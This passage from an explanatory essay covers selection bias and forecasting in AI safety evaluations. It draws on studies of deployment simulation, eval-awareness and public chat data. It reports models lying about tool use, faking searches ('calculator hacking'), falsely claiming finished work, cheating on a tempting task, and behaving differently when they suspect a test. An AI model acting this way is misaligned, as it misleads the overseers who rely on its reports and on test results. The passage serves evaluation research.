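effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

If half of the company's million users let it study their conversations and ρ is 0.02, an estimate from their data is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 2,500 users. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large 2016 US election survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, is as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

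### A sensitivity analysis

A company can't measure the bias from an unrecorded covariate, but it can work out how strong the covariate would have to be to change its conclusion. The formula that Colnet and colleagues give for an omitted effect modifier works here too. If the covariate matters only among newcomers:

remaining bias = newcomers' population share × (covariate's share of newcomers in the test − its share of all newcomers) × difference in effect

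For first-time users this is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) × 20 = −3.6 points, which accounts for the whole gap between 2.4 and 6. A company that doesn't know these values can try a range. The table gives the size of the remaining bias in points.

| Gap between the two shares | Effects differ by 10 points | By 20 points | By 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 30 percentage points | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
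| 50 percentage points | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

Suppose the company would withhold the new version if it added 5 points or more. The decision would change only if the company's estimate of 2.4 points were at least 2.6 points too low. That could happen if the effects differed by 20 points and the two shares by 22 percentage points, or if the effects differed by 43 points and the shares by only 10 percentage points.

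Analysts often judge whether such values are plausible by comparing them with a covariate they did record. Adjusting for account age moved the company's estimate from 0.8 to 2.4 points, a change of 1.6 points. An unrecorded covariate would need 1.6 times the influence of account age to change the decision. The unrecorded covariate in this example has more than twice the influence of account age, though the company might reasonably have thought even 1.6 times unlikely. The comparison is reliable only if the company has recorded its most important covariates.

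### The placebo check

Because the old version is already in use, the company can test part of the shared assumption with a placebo check, which looks for an effect where there should be none. It can measure the old version's disclaimer rate in real traffic and compare it with the reweighted rate in the old-version arm of the test. Both groups use the same version, so any difference beyond chance must come from who is in the test or how the test works.

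In the example with first-time users, the company would pass the check and still estimate the effect incorrectly. Under the old version, both kinds of first-time user receive disclaimers 80% of the time, so the reweighted rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%, which equals the rate in the population.

The outcome changes if the groups differ under the old version. Suppose the new version raises the disclaimer rate from 60% to 80% for first-time users, while switchers always receive a disclaimer. The average effects are the same as before, but the newcomers in the test now have an old-version rate of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100% = 92%. The reweighted rate is 57.2%, compared with 50% in real traffic. With 500 testers in the arm, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the company would almost certainly notice the difference.

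The estimated effect can be right even if the check fails. If an unrecorded covariate raises the disclaimer rate by the same amount under both versions, the difference between the versions is unaffected. The check is more decisive for a single rate than for a difference between two rates.

### When people select on the effect

Account age and past use of a rival's assistant are only indirectly related to the effect. But people sometimes decide whether to take part based on the effect they expect, and then their probability of inclusion is almost directly related to their individual effect.

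METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes this problem in its own research (METR, 2026). In August 2025 it began a trial to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. The 57 participants submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

| Study and participants | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
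|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later study, developers from the first study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later study, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem.

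Randomisation still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submitted and completed as assigned, but those exclude many of the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose the new recruits held back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time for those. The average saving over all their tasks would then be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, instead of the 4% estimated from the tasks they submitted. METR thinks that selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that its estimates are still likely to understate the true speed-up.

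Weighting by years of experience or type of project would not correct this selection, because it happens among similar developers working on similar projects. METR could stratify tasks by how much time developers predict they would save on each, but the strata that matter most would contain few or no submitted tasks.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. That selection happens after assignment, so it can bias even the estimate for the submitted tasks.

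METR's possible remedies mostly change the study design, and include higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and tasks chosen by the researchers. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to the AI or no-AI condition would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it to increase selection bias in the developers who take part.

### Sampling the traffic instead

Some evaluators argue that starting from real traffic is better than correcting an unrepresentative test. A company that samples its users' conversations at random doesn't need to recruit volunteers, so it doesn't have to guess which covariates explain who volunteered.

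The most detailed test of this approach comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure called deployment simulation:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
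3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, and use it to estimate how often each known misbehaviour occurs.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic from the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four "Thinking" models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

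The main comparison was between deployment simulation and Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI tests made of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These tests cover only disallowed content. The real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

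The baseline's score depends partly on counting a prediction of no change as a miss. Three of its six misses concern extremist content, where its prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change. Deployment simulation also had no advantage on the smaller changes. It was right in 8 of 14 cases, compared with 9 for Challenging Prompts. Small changes matter less to a release decision, but a company doesn't know in advance which changes will be small.

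### How close the forecast rates came

Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation is high mainly because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

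| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low.

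A useful forecast should at least be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. Deployment simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average across all 20, so the study's main hypothesis failed. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast for 8 of them. Looking only at these behaviours favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is off by at least that factor for all of them.

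Deployment simulation outperformed rate estimates from Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the replay differs from real use in some other way. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. Comparing that replay with GPT-5.4's real replies is a form of placebo check, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same in both.

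Most of the largest errors showed up in this check. If the replay had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since changed this.

This result limits how much weighting could have helped, because weighting the conversations could have corrected for a change in their mix, but not for a replay in which the model's tools or software behaved differently.

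Tools are the hardest part to reproduce because a model may act on files or websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, a second language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then tried to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra information. This rose to 49.5% when the simulating model could consult resources including the original session, the code and past tool responses. A rate of 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

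### What a traffic sample leaves out

A random sample of the available traffic is not necessarily a random sample of all traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Meng's identity applies to any difference between these conversations and the rest, however many OpenAI analyses. OpenAI could weight the sample to match all its traffic, but would again have to assume that people who share their data resemble those who don't.

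The sample must also be large enough to contain the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers set a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. They assumed that their audit finds any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. At the threshold rate, they would expect 20 cases in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of seeing fewer than ten. The evidence for this assumption about the audit is limited, because calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in these releases. They report that a replay would have revealed it before GPT-5.1 came out.

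That threshold applies to the audit of real traffic after release. By the same calculation, the threshold for a replay of 200,000 conversations, about as many as the study had from each earlier release, would be about one in 10,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a lower limit of one message in 200,000 for measuring the rates of known behaviours.

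A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in either a test on volunteers or a sample of traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the resulting bias with inverse-probability weighting. This weighting works well with traffic sampling because the company sets the probability that each conversation is included, whereas in a test on volunteers those probabilities are unknown.

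### When a model suspects a test

Weights change how much each observed outcome counts, but they can't turn a test outcome into the one the same prompt would have produced in deployment. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, each prompt has two potential outcomes under each version, one in testing and one in deployment, and the test reveals only the first.

Suppose the new version gives newcomers a disclaimer 90% of the time in real use, but only 80% when the prompt looks like a test. The old version's rate is 80% in both settings. Every group in the test then shows an average effect of zero, so every weighted average of the groups is also zero, although the true effect is 6 points. The result would be the same even if all one million users took part and no weights were needed.

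The company could not solve this by stratifying on the model's suspicion. Suspicion is part of the model's response to the prompt and may differ between versions, so it is not a covariate fixed before treatment.

Replaying real conversations can make tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of each group of conventional evaluations. GPT-5.2's reasoning before its reply referred to being in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of tests for scheming, but in less than 0.02% of real or replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, and newer models may detect smaller differences between a replay and real use.

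Suspecting that it is being evaluated doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the direction isn't obvious. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations, so the evaluations made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

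*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task designed to tempt it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The two studies are easier to reconcile if the added line worked as a hint about what the benchmark measured. The experiment took only a few days and used one task for this comparison, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

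An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for suspicion, or assume that real behaviour is always worse than a test suggests. For a version already in use, the evaluator can measure the gap by comparing test results with real traffic from the same model, as in a placebo check. Using that measurement for the next version assumes that the gap will stay the same.

### Changes in use over time

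A company tests a new version on today's users but releases it to next month's. If only the mix of recorded strata changes, the company can update the result without running another test. For example, if newcomers fall from 60% to 45% of users, the effect in the first case falls from 6 points to 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 points.

Updating the stratum shares doesn't help if the people within a stratum change. As AI assistants spread, fewer newcomers will be using one for the first time. If first-time users fall from half of all newcomers to a quarter, the average effect on newcomers falls from 10 points to 5, and the population effect falls from 6 to 3. The company's records would still show 60% newcomers, so post-stratifying with up-to-date shares would still give an estimate of 6 points.

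Rates of misbehaviour in deployment change over time. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more from week to week while a model was in use than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation doesn't come only from users. This is a reason to use the most recent conversations, although a longer period gives more data and covers more seasonal variation.

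A new model can also change what people ask. The users in a replayed conversation were responding to the old model's replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But all the releases in the study were fairly similar, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work as well for a model with major new abilities. Users would ask such a model for things that no one requested in earlier conversations.

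### Evaluators without access to traffic

Conversations are private, so usually only the company that owns the traffic can sample it. Academics, governments and safety organisations usually have to use volunteers, handwritten prompts or public data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as a developer's employees. Its argument concerns early versions of models and their use inside companies, not samples of user conversations, but the lack of traffic data also limits what outsiders can estimate.

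*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute for OpenAI's traffic. WildChat contains one million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies for a random sample of about 100,000 conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in each model's real traffic.

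The estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Individual estimates could be much further off. For the five models, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 11. The correlation with real rates was 0.65. In the main study, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

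WildChat was least reliable for six behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Neither study reports reweighting WildChat to resemble current traffic, so there is no direct evidence of how much error weighting on recorded covariates could remove. Weighting by topic, language and length might help with ordinary conversations, because WildChat has many of them, but in the wrong proportions. It would help much less with long tasks that use tools, because WildChat contains so few that each would need a very large weight. It also could not remove any difference between people who shared their chats in 2023 and people who ask similar questions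 today.

To try this, an outside evaluator would need the current share of traffic in each stratum. A developer could publish those shares without releasing any conversations. It could also publish the real misbehaviour rates of a model already in use, which would let outsiders run a placebo check on their reweighted estimates.
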